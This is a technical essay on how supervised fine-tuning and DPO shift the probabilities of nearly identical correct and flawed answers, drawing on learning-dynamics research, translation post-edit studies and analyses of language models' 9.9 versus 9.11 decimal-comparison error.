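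For the wrong token in one trained context, the limit matters less than those percentages suggest. If g is the vector of logit derivatives, a gradient step of size η on the output layer changes W by −η g hᵀ. This changes the logits in that context by −η (h·h) g, the same direction as the free-logit step, so it still lowers the logit of "11". In another context, with hidden state h′, the same update changes the logits by −η (h·h′) g, so contexts with similar hidden states get similar logit changes.

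## How training on good answers raises similar bad ones

A model uses the same weights to compute the probability of every answer, so a training step on one answer also changes the probabilities of others, including some not in the training data. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a formula for these changes and tracked them during supervised fine-tuning. Training on chosen answers alone made the rejected answers slightly more probable at first and less probable later.

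### The effect of one training step

Suppose a model takes one gradient step in a training context u, and we want to know how its predictions change in another context, o. Ren and Sutherland split the change into three factors:

Δlog π(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

The left-hand side lists the change in the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, and η is the step size. The formula comes from the chain rule of calculus, and its error shrinks with the square of η, so it is accurate for small steps. The factors are easiest to follow from right to left:

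- G(u) is the error signal in the training context. For SFT it is the familiar gradient, prediction minus target.
- K(o, u) is a similarity kernel (in full, the empirical neural tangent kernel). It converts a push on the logits in context u into a change in the logits in context o. It does so by multiplying the gradients of the logits in the two contexts, where each gradient lists how much a logit would change if each weight changed. If the two contexts depend on the same weights in the same way, K is large. If they depend on different weights, K is close to zero.
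- A(o) turns logit changes into log-probability changes. Only differences between logits matter, so A subtracts the average logit change in context o, weighted by the model's current probabilities there. A token whose logit rises by less than this average becomes less probable.

The free-logit model is the special case where K is zero between any two different contexts. If only the output layer is trained, K is h·h′ between logits for the same token and zero between logits for different tokens.

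Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for other images of 4s. It also raises the probability of "4" for images of 9s, because the network computes similar things for both. It hardly affects images that look different. Training on 9s likewise raises the probability of "9" for images of 4s. By the end of training, the network gives images of 4s a noticeably higher probability of being 9s than of being most other digits. The same happens with 5 and 3, and with 8 and 5.

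In this example, a training step on an image of a 4 lowers the probability of "9" for that image, just as SFT on the reference answer lowers the probability of "11" after the shared prefix. The label "9" gains probability on images of 4s only because the training set also contains correctly labelled 9s, and each step raises the probability of its label on similar inputs too.

The formula covers a single step. To draw conclusions about a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the *relative* influence of one training example on the others stays fairly stable. They calculated K directly for the digits and found that the ranking of influences changed little after the first 30 or so passes over the data, although their sizes changed a lot. Calculating K for a language model takes too much computation, so they estimated a lower bound on it from the observed changes in probability and found that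 this bound was also fairly stable.

### What carries over to a near-identical answer

In an answer of several tokens, the model predicts each token from a different context. Training on one answer changes the model's prediction at each position of the answer we observe, and each change is the sum of contributions from every position of the training answer.

The good and flawed answers in the decimal pair are identical at the six positions of their shared prefix, so training on the good answer raises the log-probability of that prefix by the same amount for both, whatever the kernel looks like.

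To a first approximation, an SFT step on the reference answer changes the log-probability of the whole flawed answer by the learning rate η times the inner product of two gradients, one for each answer's log-probability. (An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results.) If the inner product is positive, the step makes the flawed answer more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a paper on stabilising DPO, uses this quantity to explain how a rejected answer can become more probable even though the loss pushes its probability down. It reports that the inner product is frequently positive because the two answers share a prompt and the same vocabulary representations.

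With free logits, the inner product for a near-identical pair has two parts. At each shared position the two answers push the logits identically, so that position contributes a sum of squares, which can't be negative. At the last position, starting from 0.3 on "9", 0.6 on "11" and 0.1 on another token, the pushes mostly conflict:

| Token | Push from the reference answer | Push from the flawed answer | Product |
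|---|---|---|---|
| "9" | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.21 |
| "11" | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.24 |
| Other | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.01 |
| Total | | | −0.44 |

With the free-logit prefix that started at a probability of 0.001, the six shared positions contribute about 5.6, so the total is positive and the flawed answer's probability rises. If the prefix starts at 0.8, they contribute only about 0.016, and the flawed answer's probability falls. The prefix's contribution shrinks as training proceeds, which is why the flawed answer's probability in the free-logit example rose and then fell.

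Shared weights add two further effects. First, training at one position can change the probabilities at another. For example, learning to write "is" at position four might shift the odds between "9" and "11" at position seven, and the formula doesn't determine the direction of that shift.

Second, training on other questions can change the odds at the last position. This is the real counterpart of the 4s and 9s. Suppose the SFT data include the question "Which number is larger, 9.1 or 9.11?", with the correct answer "The larger number is 9.11". Before the last token, the model gives "11" a probability of 0.6, "1" 0.3 and "9" 0.1, so a step of size 1 changes their logits by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. Suppose also that half of each change carries over to the question about 9.9 and 9.11, where the probabilities are 0.6 for "11", 0.3 for "9" and 0.1 for "1". On that question, the wrong answer "11"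 rises to 0.66 and the correct answer "9" falls to 0.26.

The same sharing can also make a bad answer less likely. Suppose half of the training step on "The larger number is 9.9" carries over to an answer that begins "The bigger number is 9.", a context that the training data don't contain. If the model starts there with the same odds, the probability of "11" falls from 0.60 to 0.46. Which effect is larger depends on how well the network already separates questions where 9.11 is right from questions where it is wrong.

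### Rejected answers that rise and then fall

To test their account, Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH) and UltraFeedback. SFT used only the prompts and the chosen answers. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and small Qwen1.5 models, making several passes over the data. After every 25 updates, or 100 examples, they measured how probable the model found various answers to 500 of the training prompts:

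| Text scored as an answer to a training prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The chosen answer | Rises throughout |
| The chosen answer to a different training prompt | Rises throughout, more slowly |
| The rejected answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen answer | Rise slightly, then fall |
| A chosen answer from the test set | Rises slightly, then falls |
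| A random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The chosen answer's words in random order | Falls throughout |
| A random sentence's words in random order | Falls throughout |

The pattern was much the same across the five models whose curves Ren and Sutherland plot. They attribute it to two opposing effects. Training on the chosen answer raises the probability of similar text through the kernel, but it also puts downward pressure on every other answer, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. As the chosen answer becomes likely, the error signal shrinks and the indirect increase fades with it, so the downward pressure dominates. Scrambled words have little in common with ordinary answers, so their probability falls from the start.

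The downward push on other answers must happen token by token, because whole answers are too improbable to compete with each other. In one SFT run, the average log-probability of the chosen answers rose from about −130 to −90. That makes a typical answer about 10^17 times as probable, but its probability is still only about 10^−39, so its gain takes almost nothing from other answers. The push can reach contexts outside the training data only through shared weights. If K were zero for scrambled words, their probability would not change.

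Ren and Sutherland's appendix supports this. They had expected K to be very small for scrambled text, but their estimate suggested that training on ordinary language had a strong negative effect on scrambled text, especially late in training. So the kernel can transmit both increases and decreases in an answer's probability, and we can't tell from its size alone which to expect.

The evidence that similarity matters is better. When they trained a model on the rejected answers instead, the likelihood of rephrased rejected answers fell more slowly than the baseline, and that of rephrased chosen answers no longer did. The likelihood of test-set answers also started falling later than that of random English sentences. Like the training data, the test-set answers were replies to questions, while the random sentences were mostly descriptions.

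If this ordering extends to closer matches, the probability of a near-identical answer should keep rising for longer than that of an ordinary rejected answer. The experiment doesn't test this because it uses ordinary preference pairs, whose answers are not near-identical. In Ren and Sutherland's example, someone asks how to get cigarette odor out of a room. The chosen answer begins "You mentioned something about a cigarette smell" and the rejected one begins "If you tell me about your situation", so they share no prefix.

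Another of the text types looks closer to a similar but wrong answer. Ren and Sutherland asked ChatGPT to change the meaning of the chosen answer as much as possible while keeping its format. These versions usually had higher probabilities than versions that kept the meaning but changed the words, which they take as a sign that SFT may teach format more than meaning. But the printed example, "Can you provide details on the odor you noticed earlier?", means nearly the same as the original, so the comparison may reflect how ChatGPT rephrases text more than how SFT affects wrong answers.

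The likelihood of answers to *other* training prompts never started to fall, which is more worrying for the decimal case. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one way SFT causes hallucination, since the model becomes more likely to answer one question with text it learned for another. "The larger number is 9.11" would be such an answer if the data also contained the question about 9.1 and 9.11. Both the shared prefix and its correct use elsewhere would then raise its likelihood, though training on the 9.9 question would still tend to lower the probability of its last token.

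### Rejected answers that only rise

Two earlier studies found no fall in the likelihood of the rejected answers. In their pilot study for ORPO, Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen answers from the same Anthropic dialogues. For each batch, they recorded the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Both rose together, and Hong and colleagues write that the rejected answers sometimes ended up with the higher log-probability.

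Their chart may show per-token averages or totals for whole answers. The paper defines log-probability per token, but only after the pilot study, and it's unclear from the chart's caption whether that definition applies. Ren and Sutherland's values, around −100, are clearly totals. Averaging per token can't turn a fall into a rise for a single answer of fixed length, but it can for a mean over many answers, because the longest answers count most in a mean of totals. If short rejected answers rose while long ones fell, a chart of per-token averages could slope up while a chart of totals sloped down.

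Pang and colleagues saw the same rise in a much larger model. They started from Llama 2 70B Chat and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers against the known result. Solutions with the right answer went into the chosen set and the rest into the rejected set. The researchers also added the human-written solution for each problem to the chosen set, because the model never solved some of the problems. Pairing solutions from the two sets gave them 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

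SFT on the chosen solutions also raised the log-probability of the rejected solutions, and the two stayed close together. SFT on the human-written solutions produced a slightly larger gap and barely raised the probability of the model's own correct solutions.

These two studies most likely found no decline because they trained for less time relative to the amount of data. Ren and Sutherland made several passes over the same 5,000 examples, enough for a model to memorise much of the text. Hong and colleagues may have used a single pass in the pilot, as they did in their later SFT runs. Pang and colleagues capped their main training at 5,000 steps of 16 examples, or about one and a half passes over the pairs. If the SFT runs had similar limits, they may have stopped before any decline.

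The rejected answers were also of a different kind in the GSM8K data, where one model wrote almost all of the chosen and rejected solutions to a problem. A wrong solution therefore probably shares its layout, vocabulary and several correct steps with a right one. Each problem could also have up to ten chosen solutions, which prevents the model being trained from putting all its probability on one of them. Both features should make training on the chosen solutions raise the probability of the rejected ones for longer.

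The probability of rejected answers under OPT-350M may have risen for a simpler reason. The model had no earlier training as a chat assistant, so it first had to learn what a reply in these dialogues looks like. Learning this makes every plausible reply more probable, including those the annotators rejected. The same effect occurs in the unlikely-prefix case, but here it applies to the whole answer.

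None of this settles the question. A clean test would train the same model on the same dataset for one pass and for ten passes, and record both totals and per-token averages.

### Corrected translations

The closest available test of near-identical pairs comes from machine translation. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, used machine translations that editors had already corrected in professional workflows. The corrected version is the natural reference answer. The machine's original is a flawed answer that usually shares many of its words, because the editor changes only what is wrong.

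Berger and colleagues fine-tuned Tower-Base, a multilingual model, on the corrected versions. They used 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian examples from Microsoft's software documentation and related material. The editors had left 6% of the German training sentences and 57% of the Russian ones unchanged, and Berger and colleagues excluded these when comparing probabilities.

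In both languages, SFT made the uncorrected translations more probable, although the model had never trained on them. In Russian it raised them *more* than the corrected versions. The table gives the gap between the two versions in average log-probability per token, and the share of pairs in which the corrected version had the higher average:

| | German: before SFT | German: after | Russian: before SFT | Russian: after |
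|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap per token, test data | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.161 | 0.133 |
| Corrected version ranks higher, test data | 57.8% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 57.2% |
| Corrected version ranks higher, training data | 55.1% | 57.9% | 51.9% | 49.6% |

After SFT, the model still ranked the corrected version no higher than the faulty one in 38% of the German test pairs and 43% of the Russian ones. The figure was about half for the Russian sentences it had trained on. Only the improvement on the German training data was clearly larger than sampling error, so the Russian decline may be noise. Still, SFT did little to improve the ranking in either language.

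The difference between the languages fits the earlier arithmetic. Tower-Base could already translate into German when asked, but for Russian it often translated the instruction instead of the sentence. SFT therefore had to teach it the task, which made every reasonable Russian translation more likely. Berger and colleagues explain the Russian result similarly. For both languages, they add that the two versions of a sentence probably have similar hidden representations, so raising the probability of one raises that of the other. Where the two versions share a prefix, the simpler explanation is that they are identical as training examples until the first correction.

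These pairs are less alike than "9.9" and "9.11". An editor may change several words, and the first change may come early in the sentence. On the test data, turning the machine's translation into the corrected one took about 36 edits per 100 words in German and 17 in Russian, though the Russian figure appears to include sentences that needed no edits. After the first change, the rest of the faulty translation appears in contexts that SFT doesn't train on directly, so the results mix the effects of the shared prefix and shared weights.

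Berger and colleagues checked translation quality after every pass through the training data and used it to decide when to stop. So the faulty translations were still more probable than before SFT at the point where a developer would plausibly have stopped training. Even if further training would have made them less probable, a model in use would not have benefited.

### How often the worse answer ranks higher

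Chen and colleagues were not surprised that SFT on preferred answers barely changed ranking accuracy, because such training contains no information about which of two answers is better. They also measured four publicly available models that had received preference training after SFT, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B. These models gave the preferred answer the higher total probability in only 40–42% of pairs in the validation data of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with rated answers.

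Much of this worse-than-guessing result is an effect of length. When Chen and colleagues averaged over tokens, the same models reached 53–54%. Neither number is an error rate for near-identical answers, which differ in one decisive place. The annotators' choices in such data also depend on tone and detail, and two people may disagree about them, whereas the question of whether 9.9 is larger than 9.11 has one correct answer.

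The translation results are a better guide, since an editor had a definite reason for each change. They suggest that a model may rank the faulty version higher in about two out of five pairs just after SFT. I expect a lower figure for errors the model can easily recognise and a higher one for errors it made itself, but neither study separates the two kinds.

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models (OPT, Pythia, Llama 2, Qwen1.5 and Tower), all from 2024 or earlier. The more recent *Gradient-Gated DPO* contributes mainly theory on this point. The mathematics of the shared prefix applies to any model that computes an answer token by token. But the strength of the kernel effects and the share of wrong rankings could differ considerably in a current model that separates similar questions more reliably.

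### Whether the rise costs accuracy

Pang and colleagues connect the rise in rejected solutions to a practical problem, which is that SFT improved accuracy much less than training on pairs. Their own method, Iterative RPO, adds a likelihood term to the DPO loss. The term is the SFT loss on the chosen solution, averaged over its tokens. After each round the improved model writes new solutions, and these become the pairs for the next round. They tested it on GSM8K, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

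| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 70B Chat) | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5% | – | – |
| SFT on chosen samples | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO alone | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on chosen samples, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO plus likelihood term, first round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO plus likelihood term, last round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

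The last round was the fourth on GSM8K and the third on the other two benchmarks. All these figures come from greedy decoding. With a majority vote over 32 samples, the final models reached 88.7%, 87.9% and 29.1%.

On GSM8K, one round of training on pairs beat SFT on the chosen samples by 7.9 percentage points. Extra data doesn't explain this, because doubling the data for SFT raised its accuracy only to 66.9%. Two rounds reached 78.0%, while one round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, so the benefit of a second round didn't come only from more pairs.

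Pang and colleagues offer "one hypothesis" for their method's advantage over SFT, which is that the probability of rejected solutions rises along with that of chosen ones unless training includes both. The GSM8K results are compatible with this, but they also show that keeping the probability of rejected solutions down is not enough. DPO alone kept widening the margin between chosen and rejected solutions, yet its accuracy was 3.4 points below that of SFT on the chosen samples. The chosen solutions had also lost probability, which Ren and Sutherland would attribute to a "squeezing effect" of the negative gradient.

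Results on the other two benchmarks are also inconsistent. On ARC-Challenge, DPO alone provided most of the gain over SFT, so the pairs seem to have mattered more than the likelihood term. On MATH, SFT on the chosen samples came within a point of the first round of training on pairs, and DPO alone gave no gain. If SFT also made rejected solutions more probable on MATH, this did little harm to accuracy compared with one round of training on pairs.

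The Russian translation results give a stronger reason not to read too much into the probabilities. SFT narrowed the probability gap between corrected and faulty translations, yet it also turned a model that often failed to translate into a good translator. Its score on XCOMET-XL, an automatic quality metric where higher is better, rose from 85.5 to 95.3. Preference training after SFT widened the gap but raised the score only to 95.9.

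## Decimal comparison as a test case

The probabilities given so far for the decimal question were invented, but chatbots did get the question wrong in 2024. Researchers have since looked inside several models for the cause. Their results suggest that the error is only partly a case of SFT leaving a nearly identical bad answer likely.

### From a television vote to current models

The question of whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger goes back to the Chinese singing contest *Singer 2024*. In July 2024, viewers gave Sun Nan 13.8% of the online vote and the American singer Chanté Moore 13.11%, and some people online joked that Moore had the larger share, according to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). Others put the question to chatbots. Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside of Scale AI then drew attention to the failure on X. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral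 model all answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Goodside attributed the fuss to models having become good enough at mathematics for their remaining errors to shock people.

Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, reports wrong answers from eight of 12 popular models. These tests were informal, and the results varied. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) lists ByteDance's Doubao among the chatbots that failed, while The Star quotes a correct answer from Doubao on the same day. That answer compared 9.90 with 9.11, so a trailing zero in the question may have helped, or the chatbot may have sampled a different reply. On OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, one user found the error fixed in GPT-4o on August 20, but others could still reproduce it.

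The best evidence for 2026 is in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026). Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a benchmark of elementary number tasks and recorded the longest numbers each model could handle with at least 90% accuracy on each task. Claude Opus 4.6 could compare much longer decimals than the other two. Ni also writes that frontier models routinely fail at simple comparisons, citing 9.11 and 9.9 as the standard example, but gives no score for that pair. Newer models have since replaced all three.

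Reasoning before answering seems to help. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) includes a correct answer to "Which one is greater, 8.11 or 8.9?" from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. One answer doesn't establish an accuracy rate, but if a model that small can solve the problem, a current frontier model should solve it easily. The error is best treated as a well-documented failure of models from around 2024, especially when they answered directly.

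### Proposed causes

The most common explanation is that the tokenizer causes the error. If it splits 9.11 and 9.9 into "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9", a model may find the first two tokens equal and then compare 11 with 9. Zhang reports an early version from July 2024 that doesn't mention tokens, in which the models find that 9 equals 9 and then compare 11 with 9. Ni attributes the error to the tokenizer but doesn't test this directly. Ni finds that model families differ in how well they compare decimals and attributes this to their tokenizers, but the families also differ in size, data and training methods.

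Models that split every digit can still make the mistake, even though they choose between "9" and "1" at the diverging position and 9 is the larger digit. Qwen splits every digit, yet *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct concludes that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Gemma does too, and *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports error rates of 80% and 85% for two Gemma models before instruction tuning. The rate for Mistral 7B, which also splits every digit, was only 20%. Token boundaries may make the mistake easier, but the single token "11" is not the whole cause. The fourteen models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained differ only in their tokenizers, so they would be well suited to testing how much token boundaries matter.

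Another explanation is that 9.11 often comes after 9.9. Software version 9.11 is newer than version 9.9, section 9.11 of a manual follows section 9.9, September 11 comes after September 9, and Bible verse 9:11 comes after 9:9. Web text is full of such sequences. TechNode reports that ChatGPT and Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot, corrected themselves when users added "in terms of numerical value". This only weakly supports the explanation, because any follow-up suggests that the first answer was wrong, and Kimi also corrected itself when a user led it through the problem step by step, according to The Star. A better test would include the clarification in the original question.

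Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Monitor*, a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. They looked for neurons, the individual units of a network, that were active while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared decimals. Some of these neurons normally respond to Bible verses. Removing them raised the model's accuracy on comparisons by 21 percentage points. Because this was an intervention and not just a correlation, it suggests that these neurons contributed to the errors. But they might respond to any pair of numbers separated by punctuation, including versions and dates, so the result doesn't show that the model was treating 9.11 as a verse.

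A third account concerns how models represent numbers internally. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) noticed that about 80% of Llama 3 8B's errors in adding several numbers were in a single digit. If the correct sum was 833, the model was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. It also made mistakes when comparing numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. The size of the difference had little effect on accuracy, which was 94% when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds.

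To see what the network stored, Levy and Geva trained probes on its hidden states. A probe is a small model trained to predict some fact from another network's internal activity. Probes that predicted each digit separately recovered every digit of a held-out number about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva then altered the stored digits, for example changing the 7 in 375 to a 2. The model's output changed to exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected from random replacement, and came close in about half.

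These experiments used only whole numbers, and storing digits separately doesn't by itself cause the decimal error. A model that compared 9.9 and 9.11 digit by digit from the left would compare 9 with 1 in the tenths place and get the right answer. To get it wrong, the model has to misalign the digits, as if the part after the point were a whole number.

That faulty rule works surprisingly often. Take all the decimals between 9 and 10 with one or two places, leaving out those with a zero right after the point. Counting each pair once and ignoring ties such as 9.1 and 9.10 gives:

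| Decimals compared | Pairs | Faulty rule gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both with one place | 36 | 36 |
| Both with two places | 4,005 | 4,005 |
| One place against two | 801 | 441 |
| Total | 4,842 | 4,482 (93%) |

The rule gives the wrong answer on only 7% of these comparisons, and on a far smaller share if the whole-number parts can differ too. So a model could learn the rule from ordinary text and keep it through SFT on randomly chosen comparisons, because most of the reference answers would agree with it. This is speculation about real training data, but it would explain the error even if Bible verses and tokenization played no part, and it doesn't rule out either as a contributing cause.

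### A gap between internal states and answers

Some models contain the information needed for a comparison and still write the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They generated 11,200 problems and used 8,000 for training, 1,600 for tuning settings and 1,600 for testing. Each prompt contained one solved example, and the models answered with greedy decoding.

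Yuchi and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict which number was larger from the hidden state at the end of the question. They then fine-tuned each model in two ways, once with the standard loss alone and once with the probe's loss added, which rewards the network for representing the comparison more clearly. The table gives accuracy on the test problems:

| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written, after fine-tuning | Written, after fine-tuning with probe loss |
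|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

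The gap between the first two columns is large, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the model had a single example in its prompt. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, which was the correct choice in that example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama 2 switched to naming the first. These two models' 50% accuracy therefore mostly reflects imitation of the example and is weak evidence about whether they can tell which number is larger.

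Training on correct answers alone, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, removed about 80% of the errors (third column). The training included no wrong answers as examples to avoid, and the test pairs were not in the training data. Cross-entropy can evidently teach a comparison well enough to transfer to new numbers of the same kind. Adding the probe's loss helped six of the seven models, but the improvement averaged only 3.2 points.

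The experiment isn't a direct test of 9.9 against 9.11. Its two possible answers usually look quite different, so they share little or no prefix. In a footnote, Yuchi and colleagues report that models compared numbers in the *same* notation with 100% accuracy. That result would be weak evidence about 9.9 and 9.11 if those pairs came from the same generator, because most would then have differed before the decimal point, where the faulty rule causes no errors.

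Close numbers remained hard even for larger models. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, got 94.2% right overall. But when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version scored only 75–85%, and the small open models were near chance.

### The same question in different formats

Sandoval studied the error in its original form by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" 1,000 times in each format. The model nearly always failed in its official chat format. It also failed when the question and answer were labelled "Q" and "A". It was always right in a plain format, with the question followed by the word "Answer".

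Those runs are much weaker evidence than they seem. Sandoval set the temperature to zero, so the model should produce the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 99.7–100% treats the runs as independent trials, but they show only that one answer is reproducible. The reporting is also inconsistent. The error rate in the chat format is 100% in one place and 95% in another, and an appendix prints the question-and-answer prompt as the version that *works*.

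Sandoval also tried four other pairs. In the question-and-answer format, the model failed on 10.9 and 10.11 too, but it was right about 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25. In all five pairs the number with more decimal places is smaller, so a model that compared the digits after the point as whole numbers should have failed every time. It failed only on the two pairs that contain ".11", which hints that something about that ending matters, such as its frequent use in dates and version numbers. But 8.12 can also be a date, and five pairs are too few to be sure.

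Sandoval corrected the model's error in the question-and-answer format by copying in the output of the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, from a run in the plain format. This worked for 9.8 and 9.11 when the copied output came from layer 10 of the network's 32 layers. Copying in the opposite direction produced the error in the plain format. The same method did not work for 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval also reports that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered attention heads were enough to correct the error, while the odd-numbered heads never helped. This claim needs replication because there is no obvious reason why even-numbered heads would be special in such networks.

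Another of Sandoval's measurements can't distinguish 9.8 from the nearly identical 9.11, because both begin with the token "9". At layer 25, that token was far more probable in the plain format than in the question-and-answer format. Sandoval interprets this as the model committing to 9.8, but the probability of "9" would also be high if the model were about to write 9.11.

The finding that the text around a question can reverse the model's answer holds despite these problems. SFT that lowers the probability of "11" in one prompt format may not lower it as much in another.

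### How well the example fits

The error doesn't seem to begin with SFT. Sandoval also compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with their instruction-tuned versions:

| Model | Error rate, base | Error rate, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 90% | 95% |
| Gemma 1B | 85% | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | 80% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 25% |

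Sandoval reports ten runs per model, which can't produce a rate of 95% or 85%, so these numbers can only be rough. Still, most of the base models already made the mistake. A lack of suppression during SFT could therefore explain why the error survived, but not where it came from.

The error may survive simply because the SFT data contains hardly any decimal comparisons, regardless of how the loss treats wrong tokens. SFT makes "11" less likely only in the contexts it trains on and similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the SFT data for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so nobody outside those companies can check how many such comparisons it contains. Both models had also gone through preference-based training and still answered 9.11, so they are poor evidence of a weakness specific to SFT.

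In the Gemma results, by contrast, instruction tuning apparently removed most of the error. We can't credit this to SFT alone, because instruction tuning often includes preference training. The fine-tuning by Yuchi and colleagues isolates the cross-entropy loss better, but on a different kind of comparison. A direct test would measure the probability of the wrong answer before and after SFT on near-identical pairs, which neither study did.

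The example also assumes that the model goes wrong at the last token. That is reasonable for a one-line answer, but not for one that shows its steps. In the answer that Wu and colleagues print, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds that the whole-number parts are equal, then compares the decimal parts and writes that "11 is greater than 8". Its wrong conclusion that 9.11 is larger follows from that step. The small reasoning model in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* starts similarly with 8.11 and 8.9, but then rewrites 0.9 as 0.90, compares 0.11 with 0.90 and gets the right answer.

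So the two solutions diverge at a reasoning step, and the last token follows from that step. Suppose a model takes the faulty step 60% of the time. If it gives the wrong answer, 9.11, in 99% of cases after the faulty step and 1% after the correct one, it is wrong 59.8% of the time overall. Removing every slip that follows correct reasoning would reduce this to 59.4%, while reducing the frequency of the faulty step from 60% to 35% would bring it down to 35.3%.

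SFT on a correct worked solution does push down the probability of the faulty step, but it has almost no effect at the final number, which is already nearly certain after correct reasoning. The general argument about shared prefixes still applies, but the correct and faulty solutions now diverge in the middle, where the model could word the correct step in many ways and the wrong one in nearly as many.

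Even for short answers, how well the example fits depends on the tokenizer. Qwen, Gemma and Mistral split "11" into two "1" tokens, so lowering the probability of the first "1" after the decimal point also lowers the probability of 9.1, 9.12 and every other number that begins with 9.1.

A model needs a rule that works for numbers it hasn't been trained on, and making "9.11" less likely doesn't teach one. Among the 99 decimals in the earlier count, only 9.1 and 9.10 are smaller than 9.11, and the other 96 are larger. A model that had only learned to avoid answering "9.11" would therefore get nearly every comparison with 9.11 right and appear fixed, but it could still rank 9.85 above 9.9. A good test of a fix uses many different pairs, including some in which the number with more decimal places is larger.

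## What a preference loss does with two answers that share a prefix

SFT lowers the probability of "11" only as a side effect of raising that of "9", and most of its loss terms are for tokens that both answers contain. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains against a rejected answer. When the two answers are nearly identical, their shared prefix cancels out of the DPO loss, and the direct training signal is on the choice between "9" and "11".

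### From a comparison to a loss

DPO builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden score r, called the reward, and assumes that a judge's preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. The judge prefers A 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1, and 95% if A leads by 3.

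Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can supply the scores itself. They set the reward of an answer to

r(y) = β × [log π(y | x) − log π_frozen(y | x)]

The frozen model is a fixed copy, normally of the SFT model from which DPO starts. (Papers call it the reference model, but it has nothing to do with the reference answer.) The reward therefore measures how much more probable the answer has become since the copy was made. Putting these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

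L_DPO = −log σ(β × (margin − frozen margin))

The margin here is between the chosen and the rejected answer, and the frozen margin is the same margin under the frozen model. The two margins are equal at the start, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows beyond its starting value.

The constant β controls how strongly the loss ties the model to its frozen copy. Chen and colleagues worked out where perfect training would end. If a share α of judges prefers the chosen answer, the ideal margin is

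frozen margin + (1/β) × log(α / (1 − α))

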